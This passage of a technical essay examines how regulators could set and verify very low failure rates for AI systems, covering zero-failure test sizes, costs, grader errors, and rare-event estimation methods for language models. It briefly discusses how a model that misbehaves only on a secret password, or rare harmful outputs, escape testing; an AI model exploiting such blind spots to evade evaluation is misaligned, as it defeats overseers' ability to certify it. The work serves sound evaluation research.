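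Even a car that is safer for every group will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. If it halves everyone's risk, and deaths fall from 100 to 50, some of the 50 will die from mistakes no human would have made. Such a car is much easier to defend than Goodall's case, since everyone's chances improved and nobody could have known beforehand who would die.

### The size of the worst event

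A limit on the expected number of deaths does not limit how many people can die at once. If the limit is ten a year, a system that kills ten people every year in separate accidents meets it. So does a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000. The second system has a 99% chance of going ten years without killing anyone. A limit on the number of failures is even looser, because a failure can be of any size.

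The aviation scale's "catastrophic" class starts at two deaths and has no upper bound, so the same maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁹ applies to a failure that kills two people and one that kills 500. This matters less for aircraft, because the number of seats limits the deaths in most accidents. Nothing comparable limits the harm from a fault in software that runs in many places at once. Koopman and Widen give the examples of a defective update that causes a cluster of serious crashes before anyone can withdraw it, and a power cut that leaves hundreds of driverless cars without working traffic lights.

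A regulator could set a separate maximum frequency for each size of accident. If it accepts an accident with ten deaths once a year, it might accept one with 1,000 deaths only once in 10,000 years, although once in 100 years would give the same average number of deaths per year. Nobody could confirm a rate of once in 10,000 years from experience, so direct limits are more practical, such as limits on how much money an agent can spend or how many cars can receive an update on the same day.

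### Who should choose the number

The strongest argument for letting the legislature decide is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it, and they can at least vote legislators out. But few legislators can judge the difference between failure rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, and companies lobby them. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who attributes broad exemptions in the EU's AI Act to industry lobbying.

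A regulator has engineers and can revise a number without a new law. In American aviation, for example, the binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the 10⁻⁹ figure appears only in guidance, which does not have the force of law. Still, the FAA has kept the Concorde figures unchanged because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. A regulator can also grow too close to the industry it supervises.

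Standards bodies bring together specialists from many countries. A shared standard also means companies don't have to meet a different one in each market, which the UK government gives as a reason to follow the UN's wording. But a committee of experts has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and the people who bear the risk are seldom on it.

The developer knows the system best and can set a limit that suits each use, which is roughly what the EU's AI Act lets it do. But the developer also profits from a lenient limit, while others bear much of the risk. Industry respondents told the British government that nobody could define or measure a standard above "careful and competent". They may well be correct, but they would have had reason to say so even if they were wrong. A developer should be free to choose a stricter limit than the law's, but not a looser one.

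In Britain, Parliament wrote the standard for driverless cars in words, and the transport secretary is turning it into principles after consulting the public. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the final principles should go to Parliament for approval in 2027. This seems the most defensible arrangement so far, because elected politicians have to take public responsibility for the standard. But they will mainly be approving a description of good driving, so someone below them will still have to decide how many deaths per billion miles a careful and competent car may cause.

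## How much testing does a very low failure rate require?

Once a regulator has set a required failure rate, the most direct way to show that a system meets it is to run the system many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed depends mostly on the rate. If each run takes a second, an hour of testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000, but a claim of one in a billion requires about three billion runs without a failure.

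### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, independently of the others, the probability that it completes *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs a test long enough that a system with exactly that rate would complete it without a failure at most 5% of the time. This means (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

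| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one run a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 9.5 years |
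| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence makes the test about half as long again, while each extra nine makes it ten times as long.

Engineers have run tests of the sizes in the upper part of this table. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, mentions one on the scale of 46,000 demands for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. This test took place after the software had been licensed. The earlier tests were intensive, but their mix of demands didn't match what the software would meet in use, so nobody could estimate a failure rate from them.

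By the same rule, to show that a service will average at most one serious failure a month, a tester has to run three months' worth of all its users' requests without a serious failure. For a customer-service model that handles a million disputes a day, that is about 90 million test disputes.

Littlewood gives a more pessimistic version. If a system has run for some time without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the tester can claim only an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a year without a failure gives only about a 9% chance of ten more years without one.

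### When the system fails during the test

A test with a failure can still establish the limit, but it needs more runs. The tester needs enough runs that a system with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of having as few failures as were observed, or fewer. This takes about 4.7/*p* runs with one failure and about 6.3/*p* with two. For a limit of one in a million, that means 4.7 million or 6.3 million runs, compared with 3 million if there are no failures.

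The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 3 million runs, see one failure, and continue to 4.7 million as if that had been the plan. A system exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the tester allows a second extension on the same terms, the chance rises to about 9%.

The zero-failure test also often rejects good systems. A system whose failure rate is a third of the limit has one failure on average in 3/*p* runs, so it fails the test about 63% of the time. Even a system at a tenth of the limit fails about 26% of the time. Butler and Finelli use the standard terms, *producer's risk* for rejecting a good system and *consumer's risk* for accepting a bad one. The zero-failure test holds the consumer's risk at 5% with the fewest possible runs, but its producer's risk is higher than that of a longer test that allows some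 failures.

A longer test that allows some failures is fairer:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed (95% confidence) | Runs for a limit of one in a million | Chance that a system three times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 3.0 million | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 4.7 million | 53% |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 6.3 million | 65% |
| 7 | 13.1/*p* | 13.1 million | 92% |

So this system needs more than four times as many runs to have a good chance of passing. The developer could instead build a system that fails 100 times less often than the limit allows, which would pass the shortest test 97% of the time, but that is usually much harder than paying for more runs.

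A developer whose system fails the test can also try again. A system exactly at the limit passes one zero-failure test in 20, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A system with twice the allowed failure rate passes only one test in 400, so retrying mainly helps systems close to the limit. Even so, a regulator needs to see every attempt, not just the successful one.

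### Ten billion hours

In 1993 Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours between failures on average, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because fault-tolerant computers were expensive.

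These times are also too short for a proper test, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit would take 30 billion hours without a failure.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. The fewer inputs a system receives in ten hours, the higher the chance of failure it can have on each input and still meet the limit. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that just meets the limit would take an average of 1,900 years of testing to fail if it receives one input a minute, 32 years at one an hour, 16 months at one a day and 16 days at one a month.

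They warned against relying on this too much. The tester can't choose how often the system gets inputs, and slow systems usually take longer over each one.

Some AI systems are slow in this sense. An agent that files a small firm's tax return once a month gets twelve demands a year, and a tester could run a century's worth in an afternoon. But if a million firms use the same agent, it files a return every 2.6 seconds on average. It is much easier to demonstrate a limit on how often the agent fails any one firm than a limit on how often it fails across all of them.

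### Repairing the system and testing again

When a system fails in testing, developers normally find the fault, repair it and continue testing, which produces a series of versions that fail less and less often. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to that series and uses it to predict the failure rate of the latest version. If the prediction were trustworthy, the developer could claim a low failure rate without testing the final version for long.

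Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, six stages of repair had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, with each repair cutting the failure rate about fourfold. They extended the line to see when the program would reach the aircraft limit, which at ten inputs a second is about 2.8×10⁻¹⁵ per input. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The last would cause a failure about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years.

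For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli then repeated the calculation for a slow system, with one input a minute and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real use. Finding the last bug would still take 19 to 66 years. All these figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which nobody could check without running the tests the model is supposed to replace.

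Reliability also grows more slowly as testing and repair continue. Littlewood describes a command-and-control program that, after 6,380 seconds of testing and repair, ran for an average of 289 seconds between failures. After 74,364 seconds, the average was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Littlewood's explanation is that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. His research centre saw the same pattern in every data set it analysed.

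His more serious objection is that a growth curve describes what earlier repairs achieved on average, but the latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time it has run without failure since the repair.

This advice seems even more apt for language models. A fix to a conventional program may change only one line, but developers often fix a language model by training it further, which changes the numbers it uses to produce every answer. A strict regulator would therefore ask for 3/*p* fresh runs for each new version, however small the reported change.

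### Driverless cars in 2016

The best-known application of the zero-failure rule to AI is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would have to drive them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

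Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to match the human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had been involved in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. (Google's project became the company Waymo, whose cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles.)

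Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate, rather than just show that it was below a limit. The precision of the estimate depends only on the number of failures observed. With *x* failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% takes about 96 failures, however rare they are. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars.

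Comparing two similar rates is harder still. RAND's later argument for early release relied on being able to recognise a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. By Kalra and Paddock's method, demonstrating an improvement that small would take about 22 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would need 1,000 years to drive. Even then, a car that really was 10% safer would have only about an even chance of passing.

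Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" before selling their cars, because test fleets were too small. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so ordinary traffic covers 8.8 billion miles in little more than a day.

### Copies and costs

A developer can run as many copies of a language model as it likes, paying only for the computers. Ten million copies would complete Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours of testing in six weeks. If a chatbot starts each conversation afresh, a million conversations held at once are as informative as a million held one after another.

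Parallel runs are less informative about failures that develop slowly. If an agent keeps notes for months and starts to confuse two customers once the notes grow long, a million one-hour tests will miss the failure. Butler and Finelli noted that when the failure rate changes over time, the tester has to start the system in states from every stage of its working life, which takes even more runs.

The cost depends on the model and the task. Companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. OpenAI's cheapest main model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, according to *Flagship models*, the company's price list from November 2026. At those prices, a short question of 500 tokens with an answer of the same length costs $0.0003. A leading model costs about 80 times as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices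 of $8 and $40 for the model of that name, or $0.024 for the same question.

Agents use far more tokens. In SWE Marathon, a set of programming tasks that take agents hours, an average run used 31 million tokens, according to ZenML, a software company. Most of that is probably text the agent rereads at every step, for which Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens. If 30 million tokens are reread text and the other million are split evenly between new input and output, a run at Fable 5.2's prices costs $6 + $4 + $20 = $30.

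This figure is uncertain, since the same 31 million tokens would cost about $250 if the agent read them all at full price. The amount of work an agent does also varies greatly. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives an example of a one-hour coding session with an older model, Claude Opus 5, that costs $0.705. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports an average cost of $17.79 per office-work task for the same model at its highest effort setting.

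| Type of run | Price per run | 3 million runs (limit of 10⁻⁶) | 3 billion runs (limit of 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, GPT-6 Luna | $0.0003 | $900 | $900,000 |
| Short question, Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.024 | $72,000 | $72 million |
| Light one-hour coding session, Claude Opus 5 | $0.705 | $2.1 million | $2.1 billion |
| Programming task lasting hours, Claude Fable 5.2 | about $30 | $90 million | $90 billion |

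Anthropic halves its token prices for large batches of requests that can wait, but not for sessions on its agent service. A developer testing its own model pays only the computing cost, while an outside tester has to pay the list price or negotiate a discount.

For short questions, cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Almost any regulator could afford 3 million runs, and 3 billion is only slightly more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025. For long agent tasks, a large company could pay for 3 million runs, though perhaps not for every new version. Three billion would be too expensive for almost anyone and would also take too long. If each run lasted four hours, 100,000 agents working without a break would need almost 14 years.

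### Running out of different tasks

The zero-failure rule assumes that every run is an independent draw from the operational profile. A chatbot's developer can come close to this by sampling past user questions, if privacy rules allow it. Realistic agent tasks are much scarcer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes the office-work test, which has 91 tasks based on four projects with thousands of files, and each task needs its own list of checks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a programming test with 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each. Testers run each model five times per task, for a total of 170 runs per model.

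A tester could reach 3 million runs by repeating each of the 91 office tasks about 33,000 times. This would measure very precisely how often the agent fails on those tasks, but would reveal almost nothing about others. If the agent always fails on some kinds of task, the tester can find them only by adding different tasks. Even if the agent succeeded on every run, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it always fails on fewer than 3.2% of tasks. That conclusion also assumes the 91 tasks are a random sample of real work.

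Small test sets are good enough for what they are now used to measure, such as Claude Fable 5.2's score of 69.9% on FrontierSWE. But the same agent may do something much worse than leave a task unfinished, such as delete a customer's database, and a regulator might want that to happen less than once in a million tasks. A test set of 34 or 91 tasks is too small to show that the rate is that low.

Writing more tasks is expensive. If an expert charges $400 to write a realistic task and its checks, writing 3 million tasks would cost $1.2 billion, more than ten times as much as the runs. AI models could write them for much less, but the tester would need evidence that the invented tasks resemble real ones and include the odd situations in which rare failures tend to occur.

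### The grader's mistakes

Every run also needs grading, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. Most testers will use a program or another AI model to grade 3 million answers, and the grader's mistakes will soon matter more than the number of runs.

If a chatbot fails once in a million answers, 3 million runs will produce about three real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will add about 3,000 false alarms. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help, because the actual number varies by about 55 either way from one test to the next. Without a second check of the alarms, this grader can't support a claim that the failure rate is much below one in 1,000, however many runs the tester does.

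People can take that second look. At five minutes an alarm, 3,000 alarms take 250 hours, a modest amount of work for an important certificate. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they will report about 30 failures that never happened, along with the 3 real ones. A panel of experts can then go through those 33 cases slowly. But in a test of 3 billion runs, the same grader would raise 3 million false alarms, and the first review would take about 140 people a year.

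Missed failures are a worse problem, because an answer that the grader passes never reaches a reviewer. If the grader catches only a fraction *c* of the real failures, *n* runs with no detected failures support a limit of 3/(*cn*) instead of 3/*n*. To support a limit of one in a million, the tester needs 6 million runs if the grader catches half of the failures, and 30 million if it catches a tenth. More runs can't reveal a kind of failure that the grader never catches.

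The tester therefore needs to know *c*, and can estimate it by planting known failures among the answers. If the grader catches all 300 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of failures like them. But people can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the grader may do worse on the rest.

The other way is to have people check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. If they find no failures among 3,000 of these, they have shown only that fewer than one in 1,000 is a missed failure, and the limit is one in a million. To show that the rate is below that limit, they would have to check 3 million answers by hand, which would take 250,000 hours and make the grader unnecessary.

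An AI grader is also likely to miss the failures that matter most. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model that grades another model tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. If a chatbot and its grader have both learned the same wrong drug dose, the chatbot will give that dose and the grader will pass it every time. A second grader from another company would catch some of these errors, but models from different companies share many of them.

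Grading is much more reliable when a simple program can detect the failure. A program can check whether an agent has paid money into the wrong account, or whether a school maths problem has the right answer, by comparing two numbers. A regulator that wants to enforce a very low failure rate could start with these failures. But the program finds only what its rule describes. A rule that flags any dose above the recommended maximum would pass a smaller dose that is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys.

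## Can a rare failure rate be estimated with fewer tests?

A tester who knows where a system tends to fail can concentrate the runs there, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. In favourable cases this cuts the number of runs by a factor of ten or more. The saving would matter most for long agent tasks, where 3 million runs might cost $90 million, but nearly all the experiments so far have used short texts and small models.

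### Testing likely failures more often

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about drug doses, and 1% of the questions concern children. It gives a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 answers about children and never in answers about adults, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who draws 100,000 questions from the operational profile will see one failure on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

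With *importance sampling*, the tester asks risky questions more often than users do and then reweights the results. If half of the 100,000 test questions concern children, the tester will see about 50 failures. Questions about children are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The weighted total is about one failure in 100,000 questions, which is the correct rate. The 95% margin of error is about 28% of the estimate. The tester would need about 5 million questions from the ordinary mix to get the same precision.

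In general, if a question *z* has probability *P*(*z*) in real use and *Q*(*z*) in the test, a failure on it gets the weight *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. The tester therefore has to know how common each kind of question is in real use.

The estimate is right on average only if every question that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. If the tester asked only about children, the estimate would be one in 100,000 no matter how often the chatbot gave adults a dangerous dose.

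Even when every question has a chance of appearing, a single test can mislead. Suppose the chatbot also gives a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 answers about adults, which roughly doubles its overall failure rate. The test has 50,000 questions about adults, so there is a 61% chance that none of them produces a failure. The tester then reports about half the true rate, still with a 28% margin of error. In the other 39% of tests, each adult failure has a weight of almost two, and the estimate is three in 100,000 or more. These errors cancel out over many tests, but a regulator may see only one.

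*Defensive sampling* is a partial safeguard in which the tester draws a fixed share of the test questions from the ordinary mix. If the share is 10%, no failure can have a weight above ten. The tester also gets an ordinary random sample, and can calculate an upper confidence bound from it without assuming anything about where the failures are. But in a test of 100,000 runs, this sample contains only 10,000 questions, and even if none of them produces a failure, the upper bound is three in 10,000.

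### Learning where the failures are

Testers usually have to find out which questions are risky. In their study of five-nines reliability, which compared models that all exceeded 99.9%, Kim and colleagues did this with the *cross-entropy method*. They used nine school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions. The method first fills the blanks at random, then makes the names and numbers from the versions the model got wrong more likely in the next round. After ten rounds the test concentrates on risky versions, and the tester reweights the failures as before.

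This works when failures cluster, as they often did. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. In one case the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about the ratio of sugar to water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math, a small Chinese model, occurred when the water's part of the ratio was 1. The model tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem didn't require.

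The biggest saving, an exceptional 156-fold, was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. The model answered each version 16 times and only the majority answer counted. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same problem was about 6%. Voting removes mistakes that a model makes only occasionally and leaves the ones it makes almost every time, which cluster more. With the largest number of votes used for each model, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and problem was 4.6-fold.

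Voting also changes what the test measures. Gemini's failure rate on the fruit problem was 0.87% with four votes and 0.095% with 16. Most users ask once, so neither figure is the rate they would see.

Despite its title, the study did not measure a five-nines failure rate, which is 10 failures per million. It highlights estimates of about 0.1% to 0.01%, the lowest being 170 per million. The method uses the failures found in each round to adjust the mix of questions for the next, so if a round produces none, the mix stays the same. In nine combinations of model and problem, the researchers saw no failures in 100,000 versions. They left these out of the comparison and gave only an ordinary upper bound of 5.3 per million. A certifier would care most about these cases, in which the method did not reduce the number of tests needed.

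### Events too rare to find by chance

Two years earlier, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had studied much rarer events in much simpler models. In the problem it called *low probability estimation*, the tester has a precise description of the inputs and wants to know how often the output will have a property too rare to show up in a random sample. The models had only one to four layers, and the "failure" was predicting one particular token after a string of random ones. The true rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They limited the methods under test to 65,536 runs.

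One approach was to use importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the model produce the token. The other was to record the model's internal calculations on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and work out how often they would be extreme enough to produce the token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

But importance sampling fails if nobody can find inputs that cause failures. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a random-looking string computed from that input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling would also fail for a model that misbehaved only when it received a secret password, because the search would find no failures and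 the estimated failure rate would be zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that, in practice too, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true rates, which a regulator wouldn't know. The method based on internal calculations tended to overestimate, so it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. A regulator would probably also want to penalise underestimates heavily, because an underestimate can put a dangerous system on the market, while an overestimate creates extra work for the developer.

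Parulekar and Liu also proposed their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance can be broken into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but they state that it is "not a formal safety-certification method".

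### Rare answers to the same question

These experiments varied the input, but a chatbot's choice of words is also partly random, so it may refuse the same dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests that contained no tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models tested, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

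The 74% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000. It doesn't measure how often the model fails, because a request with one harmful answer counts as much as a request with 5,000. Grading errors could also inflate it. Even if every answer were harmless, an AI judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the judge used here flagged Olmo's answers to only 17.9% of the requests, so unless it made many more mistakes with Llama's answers, most of the requests in the 74% did get a harmful answer.

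Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the model's answers to estimate the risk of each request with fewer samples. They altered the model internally so that it complied more often, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 answers per request from the original model. This is a rough check for a risk that low, because 10,000 answers would contain only one harmful answer on average.

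A request's risk also depended heavily on its wording. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of just under one in a million with Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The researchers had another AI model reword it 25 times, without trying to trick Phi-4, and the risk for the worst version was 19%.

The method requires the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, and the probability it gives to each token. Outsiders can't get the weights of leading commercial models. The cross-entropy method changes only the questions, so anyone who can use the model can apply it. A regulator that wants to use Angell and colleagues' method must either have the legal power to demand the weights or trust the developer to run the test.

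### How reliable are the estimates?

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) later tested the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per estimate. On average over five runs, the estimates for the three requests were off by 31%, 44% and 129% of the true risk. The failures were not even very rare, with true risks between 0.25% and 3.8%.

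Their alternative leaves the model unchanged. The model writes many answers at once, and the tester pauses it at intervals to compare the unfinished answers. The tester copies some that look likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights so that their total stays the same. For example, an unfinished answer with a weight of one in 1,000 might become ten copies with a weight of one in 10,000 each. On the same three requests, the best version of this method was off by 14% to 26%. The tester still needs access to the model's internal state to judge which answers are likely to become harmful.

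Neither method did well on a rarer event. Liu and colleagues had a tiny model continue a children's story, and about 12 in a million continuations were toxic. They repeated each estimate 40 times, with 14,336 samples each time. The new method's estimates averaged close to the true rate, but their standard deviation was about 20 per million, compared with 37 for Angell and colleagues' method and about 29 for plain sampling with the same number of samples. Plain sampling would therefore need only about twice as many samples to match the new method, and it was already better than the older one.

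A regulator may also change its definition of failure. Liu and colleagues simulated this by lowering the level at which a story counts as toxic and reusing their existing stories. With Angell and colleagues' method, the resulting estimates were up to 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. With the new method, estimates from the versions that used the model's internal state were off by no more than 3%. A public authority could therefore tighten its rules without ordering every test again.

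The most impressive results are in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), by Yang, Mittal and colleagues. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while keeping it close to the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when the training is counted. When they tried an earlier method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), it never found verified events rarer than about one in 100,000.

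Even so, single estimates could be far off. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, about one in 20 estimates for the rarest events was wrong by a factor of 16 or more. The study's other model was larger but still small by current standards.

To retrain the copy, the tester also needs a hint about what leads to the failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A tester could train the copy to issue delete commands more often, since that failure requires one. But suppose the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, and the tester counts that as a failure too. The altered copy would produce many deletions and few overwrites, so the tester might never see an overwrite. The results wouldn't reveal the gap, because the weights come only from failures the tester has seen and, as Yang and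 colleagues write, "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

Long tasks make the problem worse because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token 1% more likely than the original does, it makes a 1,000-token answer about 21,000 times as likely. An agent that works for hours produces far more than 1,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that don't reason before they answer, though they outline how to extend their method to reasoning and to longer conversations.

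### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

Another shortcut is to measure the risk of each question in a small set and predict how bad the worst one will be in a much larger set. The prediction relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic, applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

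They first estimate, for each test question, the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. Extending the line gives the score to expect for the riskiest question in 10,000 or 100,000.

On this line, ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is that it will shrink by a third again with every further factor of ten:

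| Number of questions | Risk of the riskiest question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions once each would probably see no harmful answers, but could still learn from such a forecast that a serious problem was likely after release.

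Jones and colleagues tried this on questions that sought dangerous chemical or biological information from Anthropic's models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

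The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of questions with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 questions to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anyone has checked. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to reliability growth models, which also extend a straight line far beyond the data. (RoMA, the statistical method in Levy and Perl's certification scheme, relies on a fitted curve too.)

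The forecasts also assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. They come without a margin of error, so a regulator can't turn them into an upper confidence bound. A line through ten points depends heavily on which ten questions happen to be the riskiest in the sample.

Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory, with their own estimates of each request's risk. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and both came from the same 309 original requests.

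### What a regulator could accept

These methods are better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If a tester estimates a failure rate far above the limit and can produce the failures, people can check the most important ones by hand, and the regulator has good grounds to refuse a certificate. A low estimate is harder to interpret, because the failures may be rare or the search may have missed them.

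A regulator could still accept a low estimate for a specific kind of failure, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. It should first ask the tester to show that the method works on the same model for similarly rare events whose rates are known. It should also ask for several independent estimates and leave room for error. If one estimate in 20 is wrong by a factor of 16, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a single estimate would have to be below about six in 100 million to give reasonable confidence that the true rate is below one in a million.

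The developer's repairs can make a later estimate misleading. Kim and colleagues sensibly suggest training a model on the failures that the search finds, which would presumably teach gpt-oss-20b to multiply by 2/7. But if the tester then repeats the same search, the estimated failure rate will fall even if the model is no better at anything else. The tester needs new problems for the second search, preferably ones that the developer hasn't seen.

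None of these methods gives an upper bound on the rate of failures that nobody thought to look for, so the tester still needs ordinary random runs. These take little compute for a chatbot that answers short questions, so a regulator has little reason to accept one of the other methods instead.

For agents, a regulator may have to combine ordinary testing with importance sampling. At $30 a run, testing an agent on 30,000 different tasks would cost $900,000 and, if there were no serious failures, support a limit of one in 10,000 for all serious failures that the grader can recognise. The tester could then use importance sampling to estimate the rates of a few disasters, such as deleted databases and payments to the wrong account, and compare them with a limit of one in a million. The certificate would have to state the two limits separately. Otherwise, a buyer might assume that the one-in-a-million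 limit also covers failures the tester never searched for, such as emailing a customer's medical records to a stranger.

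## How much can knowledge of a system's design add to its test results?

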